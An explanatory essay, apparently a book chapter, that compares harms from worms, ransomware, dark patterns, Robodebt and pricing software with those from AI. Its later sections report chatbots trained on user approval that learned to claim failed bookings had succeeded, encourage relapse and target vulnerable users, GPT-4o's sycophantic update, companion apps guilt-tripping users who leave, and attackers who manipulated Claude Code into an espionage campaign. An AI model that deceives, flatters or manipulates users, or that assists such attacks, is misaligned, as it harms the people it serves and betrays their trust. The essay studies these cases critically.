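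WannaCry, in May 2017, was ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment to release them. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The English health service, the NHS, was not a specific target, but the attack disrupted at least 80 of its 236 trusts, the bodies that run its hospitals. It locked devices at 34 of them. The other 46 were disrupted in other ways, such as having to work without systems they had shut down as a precaution. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at 19,494. A security researcher stopped the locking on the evening of the day it began by activating a "kill switch" in the program.

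Slammer and WannaCry both exploited known flaws. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw behind Slammer six months before the worm spread. NHS Digital, the health service's technology agency, had warned organisations in March and April to install the patch that would have stopped WannaCry. Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected was running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. The agency had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Silicon Republic's *WannaCry ransomware attack on NHS was easily preventable* (2017) quotes Amyas Morse, the head of the National Audit Office, as calling the attack "relatively unsophisticated".

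Large computer failures don't even require an attacker, because a single fault can stop many organisations at once if they all run the same software. CeSIA's *Misuse Risks* gives the example of a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which halted flights, surgery and bank payments and caused more than $5 billion of damage.

Once released, these worms followed fixed rules, and that was enough for great speed and scale. People did optimise them beforehand, in the sense that programmers test their code, discard what fails and keep what works, but people make nearly everything they make on purpose this way. If optimisation includes all deliberate work, blaming it for the hazard explains nothing about worms in particular.

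### Search that learns nothing

Exploiting a known flaw is much easier than finding a new one, and optimisation becomes useful in the search for new flaws. Fuzzing tests software by giving it enormous numbers of unusual inputs and watching for crashes, which often indicate a flaw. Coverage-guided fuzzing adds feedback. The fuzzer alters an ordinary input at random, runs the program and records which parts of the code ran. If the altered input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further. Otherwise it throws the input away.

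Suppose a program checks the first four bytes of a file in order and stops at the first wrong one. Each byte has 256 possible values, so random guessing needs about 4.3 billion attempts on average to get all four right. A coverage-guided fuzzer detects when the first byte is right, because the program goes on to check the second. It then keeps that file and alters it further. If each alteration gives a random value to one of the four bytes, the fuzzer needs about 1,024 attempts for each correct byte and about 4,100 in total. The feedback therefore reduces the number of attempts by a factor of about a million.

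This is optimisation in the full sense, with options, scores and selection, but the fuzzer needs no model trained on examples. Google reported in 2023 that its free fuzzing service for open-source software had helped developers find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

The fuzzer can miss flaws because it searches for inputs that run new code, which is only a proxy for finding flaws. If an online shop lets one customer read another's orders, the program may run ordinary code and never crash, so the fuzzer doesn't detect the problem. The fuzzer also loses its advantage if the program in the example checks all four bytes at once, because an input with three correct bytes then reaches no more code than one with none. Symbolic execution can help with such checks. It treats the input as an unknown, works out what conditions the input must satisfy to reach a particular piece of code, and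 solves for it much as one solves an equation.

The machines in the Cyber Grand Challenge relied heavily on these two techniques. DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final in August 2016. Seven machines had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, demonstrate them against their rivals and repair their own copies without human help. The winner, Mayhem, then came last in a contest against teams of human hackers. The programs in DARPA's final also ran on a simplified operating system made for the event. Even so, machines were finding, exploiting and repairing new flaws by themselves years before any language model could.

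Fuzzing and symbolic execution are good evidence for the weak claim if AI means software trained on data, but doubtful evidence under the European Commission's wider definition. This problem doesn't arise for the worms, since no common definition would count Slammer as AI.

### Ransomware as a business

Attackers can also optimise the business side of an attack. The WannaCry ransomware demanded the same few hundred dollars to unlock a family's computer as a hospital's. A gang that adjusts its ransom to the victim can earn far more.

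Suppose that a victim would pay at most M, and that the chance of payment falls steadily from certainty for a demand near zero to nothing at M. The expected income from a demand R is then

R × (1 − R/M),

which is highest when R is half of M. For a household with an M of $600, the best demand is $300, and the gang can expect $150. For a company with an M of $2 million, the best demand is $1 million and the expected income is $500,000, whereas a demand for $300 would bring in almost exactly $300. Nobody needs a learned model to discover this. A gang can raise its demands when victims pay quickly and lower them when victims refuse.

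A ransomware gang profits from the damage it does, whereas the bank and the navigation app in earlier examples did damage because their metrics didn't count it. The more a hospital suffers without its records, the more it will pay to recover them, so a gang that maximises income has a reason to choose victims that can't stop work without serious harm. In 2021 an attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, led to widespread petrol shortages, and the company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

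The business also reduced the skill that attackers need. Some groups write ransomware and rent it to others, who carry out the attacks and hand over a share of the ransom. These attackers don't have to be able to write it themselves. Similarly, the makers of WannaCry didn't have to find the Windows flaw they used, because the American National Security Agency had already found it and then lost control of it.

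### What is left for AI to add

Older tools supplied a good deal of what makes automated attacks dangerous, but not all of it.

| Ability | What older tools supplied | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Spread across the Internet in minutes | Quick decisions inside an unfamiliar network |
| Scale | Hundreds of thousands of victims | Attacks that differ from victim to victim |
| Required skill | Ready-made and rented programs | Help when the program doesn't fit the target |
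| Discovery of new flaws | Large numbers of flaws that cause crashes | Most flaws in a program's logic |
| Chaining of steps | Fixed sequences | A next step that depends on what the last one revealed |

AI can add little to the raw speed of an attack. Slammer often sent data as fast as its victims' connections allowed, and AI could not have made those connections faster. The case for AI is stronger when an attack requires a chain of steps. A worm follows one plan, whereas someone who breaks into a company's network usually has to look around, find out which machines matter, gain access to them one by one and change course when something fails.

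The British government's AI Security Institute built a test of this ability, a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, adds results for a newer version of the model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", focuses on industrial equipment.

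| Model | "The Last Ones" completed | "Cooling Tower" completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never (16 of 32 steps on average) | Never |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts (22 steps on average) | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | None reported |

Ten attempts are too few to measure small differences. One version of Mythos Preview succeeded at "The Last Ones" three times and the other six, but two equally good versions would differ by at least that much by chance about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on "Cooling Tower" is better evidence that it had improved.

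Small improvements in reliability also matter more when an attack has many steps. If each of 32 steps succeeded independently 90% of the time and a single failure ended the attempt, 3% of attempts would reach the end. At 96% per step, 27% would, and at 98%, 52% would. Real success rates would be higher because a model can retry a failed step, but the example shows why a slight gain in reliability can take a model from almost never finishing to finishing often.

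The simulation was easier to attack than a well-run network. Nobody was defending it, setting off an alarm carried no penalty, and the model started with access to the network. The AI Security Institute therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems, and says it can't be sure about well-defended ones. Weak defences are common in practice, as the NHS inspections showed. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

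The institute compares these models with each other and with the time that human experts need, not with conventional software such as a worm. A programmer who knew the layout of "The Last Ones" could presumably write a script to carry out all 32 steps, and the script would be faster and more reliable than any of the models, but useless on a different network. The models worked out the route without such a script, so they add the ability to deal with a network that nobody has prepared them for.

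The same point applies to the institute's estimates of progress. The institute measures how long a security task, in human working time, a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means growth of nearly sixfold a year instead of nearly threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

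Human working time is an imperfect measure of what AI contributes, because older tools can also save a lot of it. A fuzzer can try more inputs in an hour than a person could in a lifetime. The AI Security Institute describes other weaknesses in the estimates. Only six tasks take people eight hours or more, few of those have been timed with real experts, and the latest models complete nearly all of them. The institute also limited each model to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per task, and the models do better with a larger allowance. These limitations make the exact speed of progress much less certain than its direction.

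### The espionage campaign of 2025

Tests with a known answer don't show what attackers achieve in practice. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the company detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 that turned out to be a spying operation using its own model. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), which summarises the company's account, the attackers manipulated Claude Code, an AI agent for programming, into carrying out 80–90% of the work, from exploring the targets to preparing stolen data for removal. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government bodies. Anthropic attributed the operation with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

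Outside experts had several doubts. SC Media notes that the attackers got into only a handful of the 30 targets, about 10–17%, which could reflect good defences or a poor method. It adds that Anthropic did not explain how it identified the group, and that no government agency had publicly confirmed the attribution. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) and elsewhere, security researchers disputed how much the model had done alone. Some argued that AI agents could not yet manage long attacks without human input and were not much more effective than decades-old hacking tools. The attackers had used common open-source tools alongside Claude.

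Part of this criticism is now out of date, because within six months a model had completed a 32-step attack on its own, although only in a simulation. The point about familiar tools is harder to dismiss, but it leaves open how much the AI added. People had always had to decide which tool to run, read the output and choose what to do next, and Anthropic claims that Claude took over most of that work.

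If the model removed 80–90% of the human labour, which is the most natural reading of the figure, the same team could attack five to ten times as many organisations. But the figure is a share of the operation's actions, and the decisions that people kept may have been the slowest and most difficult part of the labour. The success rate doesn't show how much AI helped either, because nobody has published how often the same group succeeds without it. The campaign is good evidence that attackers find AI agents useful, but we can infer little from it about how much they gain.

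### Skill and cost

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common form of security training, the player must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level exercises in the AI Security Institute's collection. Mythos Preview later succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them. If such a model did what its user asked, a person with little training could use it to do things that used to require an expert. Rented ransomware also gave such people similar help, but only for the kinds of attack its makers had planned.

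This doesn't show how many more people would become capable attackers, because the institute ran the models itself and did not give them to novices. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), a later article by Moore and colleagues, describes the coding ability of Slammer's author as "decent, but not remarkable". Attackers of modest skill could do serious damage long before AI if the right flaw was available.

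CeSIA cites research from 2024 in which AI agents attacked websites for about $10 an attempt, roughly an eighth of the price of a human expert. That is still expensive compared with a worm like Slammer, whose author paid nothing for each additional victim. The saving over an expert matters for targets that a fixed program can't break into and that aren't worth an expert's time, and there are probably a great many of them.

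Epoch AI, a research institute that compiled the public evidence on Mythos Preview, reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 did about as well as that model on a range of security tests, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. That is a fair reason to doubt the most alarming forecasts. It is less informative about slower effects, such as a rise in intrusions into small organisations, which could continue for some time before anyone had reliable figures.

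Restricting access to the strongest models gives defenders some time, but perhaps not much. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. The AI Security Institute found that a recent open-weight model trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on the institute's security tests. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed by six to ten months.

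### Defence

Anything that helps an attacker find flaws in software can also help its owner, who has the advantage of being able to repair them. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, tested this. As in 2016, machines had to find and repair flaws without human help, but this time they could use language models, and the organisers had inserted the flaws into real open-source projects. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems found 54 of the inserted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software.

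The second contest was more realistic than the first, so the progress between them is impressive. Not all of it should be credited to AI, because the leading systems combined language models with fuzzers and other conventional analysis. A language model can suggest inputs to try, interpret a crash and write a repair, while the fuzzer tests rapidly and confirms that a suspected flaw is real. Measuring the models' contribution would require running the same systems on the same software with the models switched off.

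The AI Security Institute's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a more everyday use of AI. The institute's engineers had models look for faulty settings in their own research platform. These mistakes often don't cause a crash, so a fuzzer would help little in finding them.

If both sides use the same models, the outcome may depend on money. In the institute's tests, Mythos Preview got further through "The Last Ones" the more tokens it could use, and it was still improving at the limit of 100 million. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) reports Drew Breunig's conclusion from these results that securing a system requires spending more on finding its flaws than attackers will. That would favour rich organisations, though users of shared software can share the cost, because each repair reaches everyone who installs the update.

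Many organisations don't install a repair when it is published. The hospitals that WannaCry locked out of their computers knew about the flaw and had a repair available, but had been slow to apply it. A faster way of finding flaws would not have helped them. It could even make slow organisations less safe, because a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was. If models can turn that information into a working attack within hours, an organisation that takes two months to update will be exposed for nearly all of that time.

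## Can automated systems exploit people without AI?

Simple software can exploit people, not just computers. People are impatient and inattentive, and many are afraid of official letters. A web page, a debt calculation or a shop's pricing rule can take advantage of these traits, or of a customer's lack of a better offer, without using machine learning.

### Pages that are hard to refuse

Many companies improve their websites by A/B testing, the kind of randomised trial Upworthy ran on its headlines. They keep whichever version of a page does better on the metric they track.

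Suppose a company counts subscriptions, and a designer replaces the "No thanks" button with one labelled "Other options", perhaps only to tidy the page. Some visitors who would have refused can't see how, so they accept. Subscriptions rise, so the company keeps the new button and uses that page as the starting point for its next test. After a dozen such tests, refusing may take several screens, although nobody set out to make it difficult. The company counts subscriptions from people who misread the question as successes, just like those from people who wanted the service.

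Designs like this are known as dark patterns, and Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, measured how well they work. They told almost 2,000 American adults that they had been signed up for a data protection plan, free at first and then charged monthly, which they could accept or decline. Participants learned only afterwards that the plan didn't exist. One group had a plain choice. Another saw "Accept and continue (recommended)" beside "Other options", and those who chose "Other options" then had to state that they did not want to protect their data. A third group also had to sit through timed screens of information before they could refuse.

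| Version of the offer | Participants who accepted |
|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11.3% |
| Mild dark patterns | 25.8% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 41.9% |

Roughly tripling the monthly fee did not noticeably change how many people accepted. A second experiment tested tactics separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing were the most effective, while messages urging people to act at once had no effect.

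These differences are so large that even a crude test would detect them. If a company showed the plain and mild versions to 200 people each, it could expect about 23 and 52 acceptances, and the mild version would get more practically every time. The company's objective is the number of subscriptions, and its rule is to keep whichever version gets more. This harms people who pay for something they would otherwise have refused. The company uses data only to compare two totals, and the winning page is fixed text.

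Complaints limit exploitation to some extent. The aggressive version made participants angry, while the mild one usually did not, so a company that also counted complaints might reject the aggressive version but would have little reason to reject the mild one. The mild version also worked better on less educated participants than on more educated ones, so a page can do the most harm to a particular group even when everyone sees the same page.

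The experiments compared designs that the researchers had written themselves, so they show which page would win a test but not how real companies arrived at theirs. Luguri and Strahilevitz also define dark patterns as interfaces whose designers "knowingly" confuse or manipulate users. A page that won a test might not meet that definition if nobody noticed why it won, though it would mislead visitors just as effectively. In 2020, Di Geronimo and colleagues used a looser definition, counting any interface that seemed to benefit the app instead of the user. Their finding of dark patterns in 95% of 240 popular mobile apps is therefore a poor guide to how many apps deceive people.

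### Robodebt

A government can also harm people with a fixed calculation. Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare and demanded the money back. According to LSJ, an Australian legal journal, the scheme began in the 2015–16 budget and automatically compared the welfare department's records with annual incomes from the tax office. The government budgeted for savings of more than A$1 billion.

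Welfare entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, which the annual figure doesn't show. The program estimated fortnightly earnings by income averaging, which spreads earnings evenly over the period. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, writes in Austaxpolicy that this assumed stable earnings throughout the year. Stable earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

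Take a student who earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year (13 fortnights), then stops work and claims benefits for the other half. To simplify the rules, let the benefit be A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. She earns nothing while claiming, so she is entitled to the full A$500 each time, or A$6,500 in total. Averaging spreads her A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$500 in each one. Her entitlement then appears to be only A$300, and the program concludes that she owes

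13 × (A$500 − A$300) = A$2,600.

She actually owes nothing. Averaging can also overstate a person's entitlement. If she had claimed in all 26 fortnights and reported her earnings correctly, she would have received A$7,150, while averaging would put her entitlement at A$7,800. But the scheme existed to recover overpayments, so only errors against the recipient produced a demand.

Recipients then had to show that the calculation was wrong. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that they often had to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, although the department could legally obtain these itself. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, notes that the scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year. Someone who had thrown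 away old payslips, or was too frightened to argue with the government, might pay without disputing the debt.

When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 people. The Royal Commission's report calls the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

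By the government's own figures, the Robodebt scheme cost about A$971 million and saved about A$406 million. The report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme discusses the "unreality" of the projected savings in its chapter on economic costs.

The case is excellent evidence that automated systems can exploit people without AI. The program did not learn from data, and under the European Commission's reading of the AI Act, dividing a year's income into equal parts is ordinary software. The case is weaker evidence that optimisation caused the harm. The program didn't try alternatives and keep the best, and although the government wanted to save money, it was slow to respond to evidence of the scheme's results. APRA notes that the public was criticising the scheme heavily by the end of 2016, but the government relied solely on averaging until November 2019. In the preface, which Tasmanian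 Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, Commissioner Catherine Holmes describes officials anxious to please ministers on "a quest for savings", and others who hid the scheme's lack of a legal basis. A savings target helps explain why the department adopted the method, but dishonesty and the neglect of legal advice explain much of why it lasted.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Pricing software can harm buyers without anyone making a false claim or setting an illegal rule. Economists usually expect two competing shops to undercut each other until neither gains by going lower. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, explain why this may not happen when one shop can react automatically to the other's prices. They followed the prices of allergy medicines at five online retailers and found that some could change prices within hours while others did so about once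 a week. The faster retailers tended to charge less, but their model of this pattern predicts that all the prices will be higher than if no retailer could react automatically.

A small example shows how. Two shops, A and B, each sell 12 boxes of a medicine, minus 2 for every dollar in their own price, plus 1 for every dollar in the other's price. Ignoring costs, a shop that charges p while its rival charges r earns

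p × (12 − 2p + r),

which is highest when p = (12 + r)/4. If both shops set prices at the same time, each charges $4.

Suppose B now installs a program that resets its price by this formula whenever A changes its own. A knows that B will match a quarter of any increase, so raising its price loses fewer customers than before, and its most profitable price becomes $4.29. If B's program instead copies A's price, A can't win customers from B by cutting its price. A then earns p × (12 − p), which is highest at $6, the price that a single owner of both shops would choose.

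| Shop B's rule | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a price at the same time as A | $4.00 | $4.00 | $32.00 | $32.00 |
| Reply to A with the most profitable price | $4.29 | $4.07 | $32.14 | $33.15 |
| Copy A's price | $6.00 | $6.00 | $36.00 | $36.00 |

The shops have not communicated, and the copying rule fits on one line. The only data it uses is the rival's current price. Each shop seeks its own profit, and copying harms every buyer, who pays 50% more than when the shops set prices at the same time.

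Copying raises prices only if A expects B to leave the program unchanged. Once A charges $6, B could earn $40.50 by dropping to $4.50, and if A expects that, it has no reason to charge $6. Automation matters here because it lets a shop commit to a response. For the medicines, Brown and MacKay's model estimates that automated pricing raises average prices by about 5%, much less than in the copying example.

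Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let learning programs find their own pricing rules. Each program recorded how profitable each price had been after each recent combination of prices, usually chose the best one so far and occasionally tried another. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, but their profits typically ended up 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this in a simulated market that hardly changed, so it wasn't clear that a real shop could do the same.

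Language models need much less practice to reach prices above the competitive level. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) asked models to set prices for long-run profit and showed them the results of earlier rounds. Prices rose above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Small, seemingly harmless changes to the instructions affected how high prices went, and some of the models' written plans mentioned avoiding a price war.

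Later theory casts doubt on whether such threats are necessary. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2025), Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues suppose that one seller uses a standard type of learning program that, in the long run, does at least as well as the best single price it could have kept to. The other seller then chooses its prices to earn as much as it can. They prove that prices can end up close to the monopoly level even if the second seller ignores what the first one does and therefore can't punish it. Banning programs that retaliate would not necessarily bring prices down.

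Evidence from actual markets is harder to get, because companies seldom disclose how they set prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues inferred which German petrol stations had adopted pricing software from sudden changes in their pricing behaviour. Where two stations competed, margins rose by more than a quarter when both adopted the software, but did not rise when only one did. This agrees with the experiments on learning programs, although the researchers could not see the software.

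Automated pricing can do serious harm without AI. In the worked example, a one-line rule reaches the full monopoly price. AI mainly removes the need for anyone to design such a rule or know what it will do. That could spread high prices to markets where no seller would have thought of copying a rival, but it doesn't raise the price in any one market above what a simple rule could reach.

### Chatbots trained on approval

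A chatbot can adapt to the person it is talking to, which a fixed page or pricing rule can't. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when developers train a language model on its users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training then made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely.

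In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what the tool had done, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs again, and approved of replies that encouraged it, so the model learned to give such replies. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and Williams and colleagues also found it when they trained larger models from another family.

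They then changed the simulated population in the drug and temptation setting so that only some users rewarded encouragement. These users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others' implied that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. It did this because it earned the most approval, although nobody had instructed it to look for vulnerable people.

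Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped making false claims about successful bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling instead. Charles Ofria had a similar problem with his digital organisms, which evolved a new way around each test.

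All the users were language models, and the researchers chose which ones would reward bad advice. The experiment therefore shows what training does if such users exist, but not how many real people would reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues expect the same problem with other training methods because they attribute it to imperfect feedback. That supports the view that the objective causes the harm, though the experiment didn't include a system without AI for comparison.

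OpenAI had a milder version of the problem with real users. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI believes this change, along with others, weakened the main signal that had kept such behaviour in check.

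Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's A/B tests suggested that users liked it. OpenAI released the update because of those results, then began withdrawing it completely four days after the rollout started. A web company makes the same mistake when it keeps a misleading page because subscriptions have risen. In OpenAI's case, approval ratings were a poor guide both in training the model and in testing the finished version.

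### Companions that prolong the conversation

AI companions are chatbots that offer friendship or romance, and many of their makers earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a farewell and recorded the reply. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative, for instance by making the user feel guilty or ignoring the farewell.

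| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31.2%. The paper's abstract also refers to "real farewells", although a program sent them.

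*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes Flourish as evidence that manipulation is a design choice and not an unavoidable feature of AI companions. Flourish evidently managed without manipulation, but the audit doesn't show where it came from in the other apps. Designers may have written it into the instructions, training on engagement may have produced it, or the model may have imitated clingy characters in fiction. For three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters chosen at random, and Character.ai describes its characters as created by users. The source of revenue doesn't fully explain the differences between apps either. Chai carries advertisements but had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five apps that used it, while Replika has no advertisements and had more than twice Chai's rate.

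De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by asking 1,161 adults to chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The companion gave one of six prepared replies, and participants could then leave or continue for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average further time | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
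| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| A pretence of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. In a sample of those who wrote again after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. The paper's claim of an increase of "up to 14×" fits the number of messages, but the longest average stay was about six times the control group's and lasted under two minutes.

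The replies in this experiment were fixed sentences, the same for everyone in a group, so a script could have sent them. AI supplied the 15 minutes of conversation beforehand, which may have made people treat the goodbye as a social occasion. De Freitas and colleagues did not test the same sentences in a program with no conversational ability, so the experiment doesn't show how much the conversation mattered.

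Users have described stronger pressure over longer periods. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their conversations. Companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and sometimes started unwanted sexual exchanges. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. Chen and Hiniker recruited people online, partly by approaching those who had posted about their experiences, so the study shows that these things happen but not how often. Interviews with users also can't establish whether a company intended this behaviour.

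The evidence that AI companions are unusually addictive is mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites some studies that link heavy use of companions to loneliness and emotional dependence, and others that find less loneliness or no measurable effect. Lonely people may also be more likely to seek out a companion, so a link between loneliness and heavy use doesn't show which came first.

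### Does it matter who is targeted?

Exploitation aimed at selected individuals may differ in kind from a design that everyone sees, or it may just be more precise. The strongest reason to think it differs in kind is that other people's reactions restrain a design shown to everyone. Suppose a manipulative reply wins approval from the 2% of users who are susceptible and loses as much from each of the others. Using it on everyone gains 2 approvals and loses 98 per 100 users, so any A/B test on approval would reject it. A chatbot that can recognise the susceptible users can use the reply only on them, gaining the 2 approvals without losing the 98.

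It doesn't have to recognise them perfectly. If it finds 80% of them, it gains 1.6 approvals for every 100 users, so it still gains approvals overall if it wrongly picks fewer than 1.6 of the other 98. Targeting can therefore make a tactic succeed that would fail badly if everyone encountered it.

However, this restraint exists only when the majority objects. Most people who decline a misleading subscription offer cost the company nothing, so the company gains from the page even if it fools very few visitors. Robodebt did little harm to people with steady earnings, so they had little reason to protest. In such cases, a design that is the same for everyone can exploit a minority without having to identify them.

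Selecting victims does not require AI either. Fraudsters have long traded lists of people who have paid before. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), Cormac Herley argues that sending everyone the same absurd email can be an efficient way to find victims. Sceptical readers ignore it, so the fraudster spends time only on the few who reply, who are likely to be the most gullible.

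A trained chatbot goes further because it combines steps that people or simpler programs would do separately. It can infer from a conversation that someone is susceptible, choose words for that person and continue for as long as they respond, at very little cost. The experiment by Williams and colleagues shows that a chatbot can learn to do this without anyone deciding to exploit vulnerable people. A company that wanted to target a group through ordinary A/B testing would normally have to name the group first, and employees might object or leave a record.

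A misleading web page is also easier to detect than a model that exploits only a few users, because anyone can open the page and see what it does. After Williams and colleagues trained a model with a group of users of whom 2% were susceptible, it scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. An auditor who tested it with 50 profiles drawn at random from the same population would still have about a 36% chance of including no susceptible users, and would need 149 profiles for a 95% chance of including at least one. By contrast, OpenAI's flattering update affected users widely enough for the company to recognise the problem within days.

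A small proportion of users can also be a large number of people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites data suggesting that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, about 490,000 people, show signs of an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. A service could harm most of these people and still look excellent on an average taken over all users.

Researchers have so far demonstrated this kind of targeting mainly in simulation. The audit of companion apps found manipulative farewells after only four messages, in new accounts or fresh conversations, which suggests that the apps did this by default and not in response to a particular user's weakness. To find out whether real apps also single people out, researchers would have to compare the same app's replies to users who differ only in how vulnerable they seem.

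## Is AI only a faster corporation, or does it bring risks of its own?

A chatbot trained to win approval can learn to find vulnerable users and manipulate them one at a time, which a company would otherwise need staff to do. But companies are optimisation processes too, and they pursued sales long before they had chatbots. Some writers therefore see AI as a faster form of an old danger, and think people who fear AI are really describing the companies around them.

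### Companies as "slow AI"

The computer scientist Kuipers (2012) argued that corporations are intelligent artificial agents that already share the world with people. He thought the risk of a robot takeover was very small, and was more concerned with making corporations behave responsibly.

The comparison became better known in December 2017, when the science-fiction writer Charles Stross, in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. He pointed out that a company has an overt goal, such as making cars or beer, and an implicit one, revenue, because without revenue it goes bankrupt or a larger company takes it over. It usually earns revenue by pursuing the overt goal, but sometimes it changes its surroundings so that it earns revenue regardless. Carmakers, for example, paid lobbyists to obtain laws that favoured cars over buses and trams. Stross likened this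 to the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything it can reach into them.

In the same month Ted Chiang, also a science-fiction writer, used the comparison in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) to criticise people who warn about AI. Elon Musk had described a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilisation and covers the Earth with strawberry fields so that it can pick more. Chiang thought this sounded like a technology start-up, which pursues growth without asking whether it is a good idea. He called the ability to ask that question "insight", and conceded that the people who run a company presumably have it, but he said the market doesn't reward them for using it. He believed the fears were sincere but thought they revealed more about Silicon Valley than about AI, and he worried more about the market power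 of Google, Facebook and Amazon. In a later essay, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023), he compared AI to the consultancy McKinsey, because companies might use it to cut costs at other people's expense.

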